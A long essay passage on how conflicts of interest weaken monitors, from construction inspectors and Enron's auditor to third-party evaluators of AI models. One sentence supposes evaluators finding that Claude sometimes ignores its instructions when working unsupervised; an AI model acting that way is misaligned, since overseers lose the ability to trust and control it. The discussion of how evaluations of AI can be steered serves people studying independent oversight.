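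Testwell was not the only one. The Manhattan District Attorney's *District Attorney Vance Announces Indictment in Enterprise Corruption Construction Fraud Case* (2011) announced charges against American Standard Testing and Consulting Laboratories over thousands of fraudulent concrete tests. According to Concrete Products (2012), American Standard later pleaded guilty, and a third company, Stallone Testing Laboratories, had already done so in 2010. The public clients whose projects had falsified reports included the Port Authority, the transit authority and the School Construction Authority. These are large, experienced clients, so a small private owner would probably have had little chance of noticing the fraud.

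One firm's bad character is a poor explanation when three laboratories in one city have been convicted. In response, the city's buildings department set up a concrete unit in autumn 2009 that makes surprise visits to sites, runs its own laboratory and audits private laboratories' results, according to The Architect's Newspaper.

### Private building control in England

England went further than American cities by letting private firms take over most of the building official's job. The Building Act 1984 opened building control to competition. The National House Building Council (NHBC) was the only private provider from 1986 until a register opened in 1997 and others joined, according to the Building Control Independent Panel. These firms, formerly known as approved inspectors, are now called registered building control approvers. About 80 of them compete with nearly 250 council departments.

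Wales has the same basic arrangement. According to notes to regulations before the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, the person who intends to carry out the work has the "option" of giving the inspection to a private approver instead of the council.

Part 2 of England's 2024 regulations, headed *Registered building control approvers*, bars approvers from having any professional or financial interest in the work they supervise. An approver cannot have designed or built any part of it, or be an officer or employee of a company with an interest in it. The known interests of a spouse who lives with the approver also count, so a surveyor must turn down a job if her husband holds shares in the developer. The approver's own fee is one of several listed exceptions, so a surveyor can take the job even if she earns 80% of her income from that developer.

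If clients pay for inspections, some exemption for fees is unavoidable, because otherwise nobody could do the work. But this also exempts the interest that most worried the Grenfell Tower Inquiry. Its Phase 2 report, published in September 2024, found that approved inspectors had a commercial incentive to win and keep clients, which conflicted with their role as guardians of the public interest. Competition had created a similar conflict for council departments. The surveyor who reviewed the Grenfell plans worked for a council, so a ban on private inspectors would not have changed who reviewed them.

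#### How competition reduces inspection

Competition between approvers can lower standards even when every inspector reports truthfully. Suppose each site visit costs an approver £250. A careful firm plans ten visits and quotes £3,000, which leaves £500 after the cost of visits. A rival plans five visits and quotes £2,000, which leaves £750. The rival makes more money while charging the developer less.

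Skipping inspections became easier after the government removed several of the points at which builders had to notify councils for inspection, in 2012 and 2013. The Building Control Independent Panel heard that inspectors visited some standard house types and extensions only at completion and missed structural defects. The panel wants the government to consider requiring inspections at predictable danger points, such as foundations, drainage and fire protection, with fees that cover the visits. That would stop the rival in the example from saving money by skipping them.

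Private approvers also lack the power to order builders to stop work or fix a breach. If a client refuses to correct a fault and formal action is needed, the approver must hand the job back to the council, a step known as reversion. The approver then loses a customer, and the council takes over a half-finished building whose foundations it may never have seen. The Panel heard that some approvers delay reversion to protect commercial relationships. It recommends letting approvers issue compliance and stop notices, while leaving prosecutions to public bodies.

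I would expect the notices to help only a little on their own.

An approver who fears that handing back a job will lose them the client has much the same reason to fear serving the client with a stop notice.

#### Product tests

The Inquiry found the same conflict at the organisations that test and certify building products. Celotex, which made most of the insulation used on Grenfell, had it fire-tested in 2014 at BRE, a government laboratory until it was privatised in 1997. The test rig included fire-resisting boards in critical positions, which helped the insulation pass, and BRE's report did not mention the boards. The Inquiry concluded that Celotex had acted dishonestly and that BRE had been complicit. It also criticised the British Board of Agrément, a commercial certifier, for failing to manage the conflict between attracting customers and investigating their products rigorously.

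A manufacturer chooses and pays for these tests, and a building inspector may then rely on the certificate without seeing the test, so even an independent inspector can pass on results that are not independent. The Inquiry wanted a construction regulator to take over assessing products, but the government objected that this would give the regulator its own conflict of interest. In BCLP's *Talking point the single construction regulator* (2026), the lawyer Katherine Metcalfe says that the government's February 2026 white paper on construction products and the Panel's report together describe a system that has failed structurally.

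### Taking the choice away

Developers in England can no longer choose who provides building control for higher-risk buildings. The Building Safety Regulator has been the only building control authority for them since October 2023, according to the Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities' *Explanatory Memorandum to the Building Regulations etc. (Amendment) (England) Regulations 2023* (2023). Higher-risk buildings are broadly those at least 18 metres or seven storeys high that contain homes, along with hospitals and care homes of that height.

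The regulator also has more power to stop a project than most private inspectors. The *Policy background* to the Building Safety Act 2022 describes two "hard stops". At Gateway two, construction cannot begin until the regulator is satisfied with the design. At Gateway three, the regulator inspects the finished building and decides whether to issue the completion certificate required before residents can move in.

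Clients can still choose who inspects most building work. The Building Control Independent Panel proposes to end this in two steps. At first, new public bodies independent of councils would choose the inspector, though clients could state a preference. Later, these bodies would allocate each job according to competence, capacity and risk. Private firms could continue to inspect under both systems.

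The Panel considered letting the new bodies inspect buildings as well as allocate the work, but prefers to separate these roles because a body that did both might favour its own staff. It sees a related problem at the Building Safety Regulator, which makes decisions on higher-risk buildings and also oversees the performance of building control generally. A separate national body could take over those decisions.

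None of this is law yet. In its initial response to the Building Control Independent Panel, published in May 2026, the government accepted the overall diagnosis and promised more analysis, with consultation where required. Tresham, of the law firm Gowling WLG, reads a separate government document as agreeing with the Panel's principles, but that agreement does not set a date for developers to lose their choice.

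### Certifiers in New South Wales

New South Wales has let private certifiers compete with councils since 1998. As with American special inspections, a builder cannot appoint the certifier unless the builder also owns the land. This helps a family who hire a builder to build a house, because the builder cannot choose a friendly certifier. It does little for someone who buys a flat from a developer, because the developer owned the land when it appointed the certifier.

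Peter Shergold and Bronwyn Weir reviewed Australian building regulation for the country's building ministers in *Building Confidence* (2018). They saw potential for conflicts of interest in private certification but did not recommend handing all the work back to councils. They called for minimum legal controls on conflicts, a code of conduct, stronger supervisory powers for private surveyors and a duty to report certain problems.

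Public pressure grew when residents had to leave Opal Tower, a new apartment block in Sydney, after cracks appeared on Christmas Eve 2018. The state's later reforms still let developers choose their certifier but put a public inspector above the certifier. Under a 2020 law, developers must tell the state when an apartment building is nearing completion. State inspectors can then enter the site and, if they find serious defects, block the occupation certificate.

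England stopped letting developers choose the monitor for its tallest buildings, while New South Wales still lets them choose but has added checks by public inspectors. The New South Wales approach needs fewer public inspectors because they don't have to visit every building, but an inspector who arrives near the end of construction may find the important parts already covered by plasterboard. No experiment like the one in Gujarat has compared the two approaches, and differences in defect rates between England and New South Wales would be hard to attribute solely to how monitors are appointed.

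### Speed, capacity and expertise

Supporters of private inspection can point out that councils may have no inspectors available. England is around 2,000 inspectors short, and 1,500 are likely to retire by 2035, according to regulator data that the Building Control Independent Panel cites. Councils often train inspectors, then lose them within a few years to better-paying private firms. Returning all the work to councils could easily leave more surveyors as overloaded as Grenfell's.

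Private firms can also specialise. An approver that works on hospitals across the country will probably know more about them than a council that sees one every decade. The Panel acknowledges that many developers chose private approvers for speed and commercial flexibility. A developer who has borrowed £40 million at 8% pays about £61,500 in interest each week, or over £1.2 million during a 20-week wait.

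Delays at England's new regulator gave these arguments some support. It was supposed to decide Gateway two applications for new buildings within 12 weeks, but by 2025 many applicants had waited more than six months. The delays affected safety as well as profits, because the regulator also has to approve major work on existing towers, including the replacement of dangerous cladding. Residents had to live behind the old cladding while they waited. In June 2025 the government announced a fast-track process, more staff and plans to move the regulator out of the Health and Safety Executive.

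Still, the delays are weak evidence against independent appointment. The regulator was new, it introduced demanding paperwork, and it drew on the same small pool of inspectors as everyone else. It also complained that many applications lacked the necessary information. A public body that only assigned jobs to existing private firms would avoid some of these problems, but it would still need time to set up. The Panel takes the regulator's difficult start as a reason to phase in its own reforms slowly.

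### The Engineer under FIDIC contracts

Inspectors and certifiers mostly decide whether a building meets the rules. On many large international projects, another monitor, the Engineer, decides who should bear the cost when something goes wrong. These projects use standard contracts from FIDIC, the International Federation of Consulting Engineers. Under FIDIC's Red Book, the client (the "Employer") appoints and pays an engineering firm to act as the Engineer, which supervises the work, certifies payments and determines the contractor's claims.

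Suppose a contractor hits hard rock that the ground survey did not show, and claims 60 extra days and $2 million. If the Engineer agrees, its own client must pay. The Engineer's firm may also have designed the works and commissioned the survey, so ruling for the contractor could amount to admitting its own mistake. The decision therefore poses what accountants call self-interest and self-review threats.

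FIDIC's standard contracts have changed how impartial the Engineer must be. The 1987 edition required the Engineer to act impartially. The 1999 edition generally treated the Engineer as acting for the Employer, but required a "fair determination" of claims. The 2017 edition requires the Engineer to act neutrally when determining claims, and the Employer cannot require the Engineer to get its consent first. The Employer can replace the Engineer after 42 days' notice, subject to the contractor's reasonable objections, and can hire another firm for its next project.

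English courts have long expected professionals in this position to act fairly. In *Sutcliffe v Thackrah* (1974), an architect had certified too much money for a builder, who then became insolvent. The House of Lords allowed the client to sue the architect for negligence, and said that an architect who certifies payments must act fairly between client and builder. A contractor can invoke this duty in court, but it does not remove the pressure on a fair-minded engineer who wants more work from the client.

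FIDIC's main remedy is a second decision-maker whom both sides choose. Under older contracts, a dispute went back to the Engineer for a decision before arbitration. The 1999 edition gave that job to a dispute board of one or three people, and the 2017 edition calls for the board to be in place from the start so that it can also help prevent disputes. The two sides share its fees equally, and neither can dismiss a member without the other's agreement.

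In the rock example, the 2017 procedure would run like this once the contractor has submitted its full claim:

1. The Engineer has 42 days to help the two sides agree, then another 42 days to make a determination.
2. A side that disagrees has 28 days to give notice, and the dispute must go to the board within a further 42 days.
3. The board has 84 days to decide. Both sides must comply with its decision straight away, although either can still take the dispute to arbitration.

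That adds up to as much as 238 days, or about eight months. A board member who wants future work has to stay acceptable to both employers and contractors, so the commercial pressures roughly cancel out. Some parties delay appointing a board to save money, and then have to agree on its members during a dispute.

The arrangement suits disputes between two well-informed companies that can hire lawyers and will notice if they lose money. It does not protect anyone else, because if the employer and contractor both want to save money on fire doors, neither has any reason to call the board.

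### Integrity monitors in New York

In New York, a contractor may pay the integrity monitor that watches it even though it did not appoint that monitor. These monitors, formally called independent private sector inspectors general (IPSIGs), are private firms of investigators, lawyers, accountants and sometimes engineers that look for fraud, bribery, false invoices and other misconduct. The idea grew out of efforts to drive organised crime from the city's construction industry in the late 1980s and 1990s.

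Typically, a contractor makes the best bid for a public job, but the city doubts the contractor's honesty, perhaps because prosecutors have charged a former executive. The city can reject the bid and pay more for someone else, or award the contract on condition that the contractor accepts a monitor. The city's Department of Investigation chooses or approves the monitor and receives its reports, while the contractor pays for the monitor.

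Because the contractor cannot dismiss the monitor, the monitor does not lose future fees from the contractor by reporting padded invoices. If anything, the monitor has a reason to impress the department, which may appoint it again.

A contractor can still put pressure on the monitor by disputing its invoices or paying them late, which matters to a small monitoring firm. An agency could prevent this by collecting the money in advance and paying the monitor itself. A monitor that charges by the hour can also keep finding reasons to stay, because the department that chooses it doesn't bear the cost.

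A public agency may also have reasons to prefer a report that raises no serious problems. A school authority that has promised to open a building in September, for example, will not welcome news in August that the contractor falsified its records. It helps if the monitor answers to an investigations department rather than to the agency waiting for the building.

The contractor does not always pay for the monitor. During the clean-up of the World Trade Center site after the September 2001 attacks, the city used public money to hire four monitoring firms, one for each of the main construction managers. The work was too urgent for the city to follow its normal contracting procedures, and the monitors checked records such as timesheets and truck movements while the work went on.

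Little public evidence exists on how well integrity monitors work. Many of their reports stay confidential, and a contractor that behaves well under a monitor might have behaved well anyway. Imposing a monitor also depends on the contractor wanting something from the public body. A firm that needs city contracts will accept a monitor it did not choose, but a private developer building on its own land has no reason to unless a law, a lender or a prosecutor requires it.

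## Other business, shareholdings and personal ties

Rules about who appoints and pays a monitor usually cover only the assessment. A monitor may also sell the assessed party something else, own its shares or hope to work there later, and any of these can be worth more to the monitor than the assessment fee.

The inspection firm in the earlier calculation made $50,000 a year from one client, and honesty paid only if the chance of discovery was above 4.5%. If the client also bought design advice, at a profit to the firm of $200,000 a year, losing the client would cost the firm $250,000 a year for six years, or $1.5 million. With the other assumptions unchanged, an honest report would cost the firm an expected $675,000, and honesty would pay only if the chance of discovery were above 22.5%. A regulator who looked only at the inspection fee would miss this stronger incentive to be dishonest,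 because the fee would be the same.

Buying advice from the firm that inspects it also gives a client a quieter way to punish that firm. Dismissing an inspector looks suspicious and in some places needs official approval, but nobody outside would notice if the client stopped buying the advice.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron, an energy company, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen $25 million for audit work in 2000 and $27 million for other services. Andersen had audited Enron since the mid-1980s. For part of that time it had also run Enron's internal audit, so it was relying on controls its own staff had tested.

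Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, a few weeks after it cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by nearly $600 million. Much of the correction concerned partnerships run by members of Enron's finance staff, which had kept debts and losses out of Enron's accounts. An inquiry by Enron's board found that its auditor, Andersen, had charged $5.7 million for advice on these partnerships, on top of its regular audit fee. Andersen's auditors were therefore reviewing accounting that their own firm had helped shape.

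In February 2001, Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They considered, among other things, that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and they decided to keep it. The next month, Andersen removed Carl Bass, one of its in-house accounting specialists, from Enron matters after Enron complained about him. Bass had objected to some of Enron's methods.

The $52 million Enron paid Andersen was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. DeAngelo's reasoning implies that a firm with so many other clients should have been hard to sway. Andersen lost those clients and collapsed within a year, but that risk had not deterred its partners in Houston, whose careers depended on Enron far more than the firm did.

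*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) uses Enron as a warning for AI. It says Andersen earned millions from consulting for Enron and ignored problems to avoid upsetting a valuable client. That is plausible, but the consulting fees cannot fully explain Andersen's conduct. Enron also paid $25 million a year for its audit, which was enough to make it a client worth keeping.

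### The Sarbanes-Oxley bans

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It bars the auditor of a company listed in the United States from selling that company a list of other services:

- bookkeeping, and the design of financial information systems
- valuations and actuarial work
- internal audit
- management and personnel functions
- broking, investment advice and investment banking
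- legal services, and expert services unrelated to the audit

Most of the banned services would leave the auditor checking its own work or acting as part of the client's management. Tax advice is still legal if the client's audit committee, a group of directors independent of management, approves it in advance. The ban would have stopped Andersen from running Enron's internal audit. It might not have stopped all the advice on the partnerships, because an auditor may still discuss with a client how accounting rules apply to a planned deal.

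The Act also addresses personal ties by requiring the partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it to rotate off after five years. This weakens friendships with the client's managers and brings in someone who has no past decisions to defend. But the firm can stay, so the new partner inherits the same valuable client and a colleague's earlier judgements about it. The new partner also knows less about the business, at least for the first year.

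Another section bars a firm from auditing a company if someone who worked on the company's audit becomes its chief executive, chief financial officer or chief accountant within a year. Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, had come from Andersen, its auditor.

#### Whether consulting fees distort audits

The evidence that non-audit fees corrupt audits is weaker than the Enron case might suggest. Researchers couldn't study the question until early 2001, when American companies began disclosing what they paid their auditors, and two of the first studies disagreed.

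*The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Quality* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) looked for signs of earnings management, the use of leeway in accounting rules to report a convenient profit. For example, a company can raise this year's profit by lowering its estimate of how many customers will never pay. The researchers used a standard model to predict the size of such adjustments from a company's sales and assets, and treated any difference from the prediction as discretionary. Companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors had larger discretionary adjustments and were more likely to just meet or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts.

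In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied going-concern opinions, which auditors must issue when they have substantial doubt that a client can survive the next year. Clients dislike these opinions because they may make lenders and suppliers less willing to deal with them. Among more than a thousand financially distressed companies, they found no significant link between non-audit fees and the auditor's willingness to issue a going-concern opinion.

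Both results could be right. An auditor might give way to a client over a bad-debt estimate, where several figures are defensible, and still warn of a likely bankruptcy that would bring lawsuits within months. But the first result may also partly reflect the kind of company that buys consulting. A fast-growing company needs more advice and tends to have unusual accounts, even if its auditor is strict. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Independence?*, adjusted the model for companies' recent performance and found no systematic evidence that auditors had given way.

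A better test is whether the accounts later turned out to be wrong. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, compared companies that had to correct their accounts with similar companies that did not. They found no consistent link between corrections and fees for internal audit or financial systems, two of the services Congress had banned. Companies that bought more tax advice from their auditors had fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditors learned something useful about the business from the tax work. Companies that paid their auditors more for miscellaneous services had more corrections.

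None of these studies assigned consulting contracts at random, so their evidence is weaker than that from the Gujarat experiment. They suggest, however, that most auditors with consulting contracts were not doing what Andersen did. The case for the bans rests more on the risk of auditors reviewing their own work, and on outsiders being unable to tell from the accounts which auditors yielded to their clients.

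### Two legal tests for technology auditors

Legislators have since written independence tests for people who audit software and online platforms. Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must pay for an independent audit at least once a year, covering such things as how they handle illegal content and the risks their systems create. The audit firm must have no conflicts of interest with the platform, and in particular:

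- It must not have sold the platform non-audit services related to the matters it audits in the 12 months before the audit, and must commit not to do so for 12 months afterwards.
- It must not have carried out these audits for the platform for more than ten years in a row.
- Its fee must not depend on the result.

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or screens people for jobs and promotions. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias by sex, race and ethnicity within the past year. The city's rules require the auditor to be capable of objective and impartial judgement. They exclude anyone who has ever been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool. They also exclude anyone who, during the audit, has an employment relationship with the vendor or with an employer that wants to use the tool, or has a direct or material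 indirect financial interest in either.

The table shows which relationships the specific tests would catch.

| Relationship | Digital Services Act | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor helped to design the audited system six months ago | Yes | Yes |
| Auditor helped to design it three years ago | No | Yes |
| Auditor earns ten times the audit fee from unrelated tax advice | No | No |
| Auditor receives its fee only if the company passes | Yes | No |
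| Auditor has done the job for twelve years running | Yes | No |
| Auditor owns a large block of the company's shares | No | Yes |
| Auditor resells the audited product to its own customers | No | Yes |
| Lead auditor takes a job at the company a month later | No | No |

A relationship marked "No" may still be illegal, because both laws also have general wording about conflicts or impartiality that might cover it. But the auditor and the company that hires it are the first to interpret that wording, and both want the audit to go ahead.

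Each list includes items that the other omits. Neither covers a large fee for other work, as in the Enron case, unless that work concerns the matters under audit. In both cases, the assessed company, or an employer that wants to use the company's tool, can also choose the auditor.

### Accenture's business with Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, the AI company Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work, which includes testing Anthropic's models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) put the expected investment at $1 billion or more from each company over five years.

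Accenture and Anthropic were already in business together. In December 2025 Anthropic had announced a joint Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help large organisations adopt its model, Claude, and about 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on the model. Accenture was the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

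Anthropic's account is that Accenture's experience of deploying AI in many industries is a reason to choose it, because the firm knows how businesses actually use these models. The company also stressed that evaluators do not reduce its own responsibility for safety. It would pay Accenture directly because the work was urgent, but it thought the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The deal is not exclusive, and Anthropic promised to add other evaluators, as ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reported. (By mid-October it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, similar access.)

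On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published an open letter arguing, among other things, that evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier AI companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasted this with the joint business group. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) pointed out that the two companies' press releases did not mention the potential conflict. Anthropic did not respond to NPR's request for comment.

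Anthropic's concession about funding does not address its joint business with Accenture. Even if a government paid for all of Faculty's evaluation work, Accenture would still earn money by helping other companies install Claude. If Faculty's evaluators found that Claude sometimes ignores its instructions when it works unsupervised, a bank that was about to hire Accenture to install Claude might postpone the project. Accenture would then lose the work, even if Anthropic accepted the finding without complaint. Enron's auditor faced pressure from a client that could take its money elsewhere, but much of the pressure on Accenture would come from its other customers, so a rule that counted only Anthropic's payments to Accenture would not cover it.

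The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) bars auditors from having direct business relationships with their audit clients, apart from selling them permitted services or buying from them as ordinary customers. In the 1990s Ernst & Young audited the software company PeopleSoft while its own consultants earned hundreds of millions of dollars installing PeopleSoft's products for other businesses. In 2004 an administrative judge barred Ernst & Young from taking on new listed audit clients for six months, although the SEC had not claimed that the audits were wrong. An audit firm with a joint business group like Accenture's would very probably break the same rule, although merely using Claude Code might not. Local Law 144's test excludes anyone involved in using or distributing a tool, so it would exclude Accenture on both grounds.

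In Accenture's defence, Anthropic accounts for a small part of its revenue of around $70 billion a year, and a scandal over a dishonest evaluation could drive away many other clients. Accenture can also supply more trained people than any nonprofit evaluator. But Andersen was large too, and the Accenture managers who run the Claude business depend on Anthropic much more than the whole firm does. Accenture could reduce the problem by giving Faculty's evaluators separate managers and bonuses that don't depend on Claude sales.

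One of OpenAI's assessors, Goodfire, has a similar tie. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce as independent assessors, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Goodfire sells tools for examining the inner workings of AI models, and OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A company that turns down that much money may be fairly hard to influence, but an assessor that hopes for such an offer has an obvious reason to please the company it assesses.

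### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A monitor can also have a customer that its readers don't know about. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath, a test for AI models made up of very hard mathematics problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them, compared with around 2% for earlier models. Epoch did not add a note to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support until then.

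OpenAI had commissioned the problems. It also had access to most of them and to their solutions, while its competitors did not. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this, and some complained in January 2025.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and he thought it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch was creating a holdout set of problems, without giving OpenAI the solutions, to check results independently.

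There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. That doesn't show that OpenAI's December result was false, because OpenAI had tested a different model with more computing power, and Epoch had since changed the problem set.

The late disclosure still did harm. For six weeks, anyone who read about FrontierMath would have assumed that no AI company had seen the answers. Contributors didn't know they were working for OpenAI, so they couldn't decide whether they wanted to. The holdout set was the most useful part of Epoch's response, because it let outsiders check OpenAI's score without trusting a promise.

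### Shares, former colleagues and future jobs

People who know how to test frontier AI often learned it at a frontier AI company. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Barnes, explains that companies' arguments that their models are safe increasingly depend on details of how they trained them. METR therefore has to compete with those companies for staff. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and METR's staff have included former employees of both and of Anthropic, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*.

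Testers who used to work at an AI company may still own shares in it. AI companies pay partly in equity, and former staff usually cannot sell it until some time has passed, as Koivula and Tlaie note. A tester with $2 million of shares in her old employer would lose $100,000 if her report delayed a major model and the company's value fell by 5%. Most reports would barely affect the value of such a large company, so her incentive to soften them would usually be smaller. It would be strongest when she found a very serious problem, which is when readers most need her to be frank.

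Obligations to an employer can also continue after the job ends. Barnes has written that when she left OpenAI she signed a release with a non-disparagement clause, though she has since had legal advice that it was probably unenforceable. OpenAI said in May 2024 that it would release former staff from such clauses. While in force, such a clause could deter a founder from criticising the company her organisation assesses, regardless of who funds the organisation.

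Critics have also pointed to possible ties among METR's donors. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, questioned its independence because of links to Anthropic's investors and staff. The writer Kevin Bass alleged that the Anthropic shares of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help to fund foundations that support METR. Protos, in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, did not verify the claim, and the head of one of those foundations denied that it had received the shares. METR's public list of major supporters does not include either foundation, but the list is incomplete. Even if the money did reach METR this way, it could change a report only if the donor influenced METR or METR guessed what the donor wanted. A fee from Anthropic itself would be a much more direct tie.

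Future jobs may matter more than past ones. A tester at a nonprofit knows that the company she is assessing could pay her several times as much, and she may not want its research chief to remember her as unreasonable. The prospect of a job could also make her more rigorous, since a company might hire the tester who found the most faults. Mikita Balesni worked at Apollo Research before he joined OpenAI. After leaving OpenAI in 2026, he publicly criticised it for haggling with outside auditors over small improvements in access. One case proves little about others, but it shows that working for a company doesn't always stop someone from criticising it later.

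#### Free credits

AI companies also often let evaluators use their models for free, a benefit that looks less like payment. Running a frontier model costs money, and companies otherwise charge for it by the token, a small chunk of text.

When an evaluator spends free tokens on testing the company's own model, they give it the access it needs for the evaluation. But METR also uses its "significant free tokens" for general research and engineering that it would otherwise have to pay for, and it could lose this benefit just as it could lose a fee. In one report, as NPR noted, METR disclosed that free use and access to unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

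### What the evaluators' own policies cover

METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports. The donation ban, as worded on METR's website, does not mention former employees who still hold shares, so they could apparently donate. A company can also have influence without paying. METR assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 without payment, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

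Transluce is also a nonprofit. Its head of governance, Conrad Stosz, chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group behind a voluntary standard called AEF-1. Evaluators who adopt it answer questions about each assessment, including any conflicts of interest. Their answers can reveal a tie that a general funding policy would not cover, such as one tester's shares, but only if they answer fully.

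Apollo Research began in 2023 as a project sponsored by a charity and later became a public benefit corporation, a company that has a stated public purpose but can take investors and make profits. It can therefore sell services to the companies it assesses, which could make it less dependent on a few donors. But a large contract with one AI company would create the kind of conflict of interest that Arthur Andersen had as both Enron's auditor and its consultant. Readers of Apollo's reports need to know what other services it sells and who buys them.

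OpenAI agreed to supply both Transluce and Apollo with computing power for their 2026 assessments, which gives them a tie similar to the one METR has through free tokens. Of the three, METR has the clearest public rule against accepting money from companies. Readers therefore don't have to ask about its fees, though the rule doesn't make its judgement better than the others'.

### Cooling-off, divestment, recusal and disclosure

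A cooling-off period gives loyalties and inside knowledge time to fade. If a tester left an AI company last March, a one-year rule would bar her from assessing its models until this March. This is a serious drawback in AI, because the company may have replaced every model she knew by then. The rule also doesn't remove the conflict of interest created by her shares in the company, which could double in value during that year.

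Delaying moves in the other direction, from evaluator to AI company, is harder. A Californian nonprofit such as METR probably could not enforce a contract barring staff from joining an AI company after they leave, because California voids most agreements that restrict where people may work. Sarbanes-Oxley avoids this problem by letting an auditor take a senior job at a company they audited but requiring the company to then find another audit firm. A law on AI evaluation could copy this rule.

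Divestment, or selling the shares, removes that tie completely. Barnes sold all her OpenAI equity to reduce any real or perceived conflict with METR's work. Someone whose former employer won't let them sell yet needs another remedy in the meantime.

Recusal means stepping aside from a particular assessment. It works well when, for example, a tester's husband works at Anthropic and five colleagues can test Claude without her. A founder's recusal works badly because the people who take over still report to her. Recusal can't help when the whole organisation has the tie, because replacing one employee with another doesn't remove it.

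A sensible policy combines these remedies. For example, *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025), from the AI news outlet Transformer, bars staff from owning individual shares in companies the outlet covers. A reporter whose spouse works for an AI company may not cover that company directly and must disclose the relationship when writing about its competitors.

Disclosing a tie does not remove it. An evaluator who reports that she holds $2 million of a company's shares will lose just as much from a finding against the company as if she had kept the holding secret. Readers are supposed to correct for this, but they cannot know by how much.

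Disclosing a conflict of interest may even make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar. Advisers, who could examine the jar more closely, gave them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the guess was high. Their average suggestion was about $20 when the guessers did not know about this incentive, and about $24 when they did. These advisers may have felt free to exaggerate once the guessers had been warned, or they may have expected the guessers to discount the advice. The guessers did discount it, but by too little, and they earned less than people who had no warning.

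Judging a jar of coins is very different from judging a safety report, and professional readers may be better at discounting conflicted advice than these volunteers were. Disclosure also helps people who can act on it. A regulator can reject the evaluator, a hospital can ask for a second opinion, and a mathematician can decline to write problems for OpenAI. They need to know about the tie before they rely on the work or contribute to it, but Epoch's contributors learned of its tie to OpenAI after they had handed over their problems.

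## Control over what the monitor may examine and publish

A monitor can take no money from the assessed party, owe its appointment to someone else and still produce a report that suits that party. Suppose that the residents of a new apartment block ask an engineer to check their balconies. She charges nothing and has no connection with the developer. But the developer holds the drawings, the test records and the keys to the unsold flats, so she has to accept its conditions. They give it seven ways to steer her report:

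1. **The question.** The developer agrees to a check of whether the balconies match the approved drawings. She can truthfully answer yes even if the drawings specify too little steel.
2. **The evidence.** It sends her the test certificates for 12 of the 80 balconies, and it picks the 12.
3. **The time.** She gets one day on site, so she looks at four balconies and relies on the builder's photographs for the rest.
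4. **Repeat tests.** She may read the results of a load test but may not load a balcony herself.
5. **The draft.** The developer reads her report first and corrects a wrong date, which is useful. It also asks her to change "inadequate" to "could be improved".
6. **Redaction.** It removes a page about waterproofing, which it calls a trade secret.
7. **The next job.** She would like to inspect the developer's other blocks, and it can refuse to let her in.

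Every sentence in the monitor's report could be true, yet residents could not tell from it that a question was never asked. If a page were blacked out, they would at least know that something was missing.

### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2011 Facebook settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, that it had misled users about their privacy. The resulting order took effect in August 2012 and required an outside assessment of Facebook's privacy programme every two years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) as its assessor, according to the Daily Herald. In a letter accompanying the first report, Facebook (2013) described its assessor as qualified, objective and independent.

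For the two years to February 2015, PwC (2015) examined "Management's Assertion", a statement in which Facebook described its own privacy programme and claimed that it met the order's requirements. PwC (2017) did the same for the next two years. In this kind of examination, the company writes the claim and the accountant checks whether it is fair, so PwC's question was narrower than whether users' data was safe.

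Facebook's programme consisted of nine assertions, supported by 61 controls, which are procedures meant to prevent particular failures. PwC asked staff about the controls, watched them in use and inspected records. If a control required an employee to review each new app, PwC could pick some apps and look for evidence of a review. This would show whether employees followed the procedure, but not what an app's developer later did with users' data, unless Facebook had also listed a control for that.

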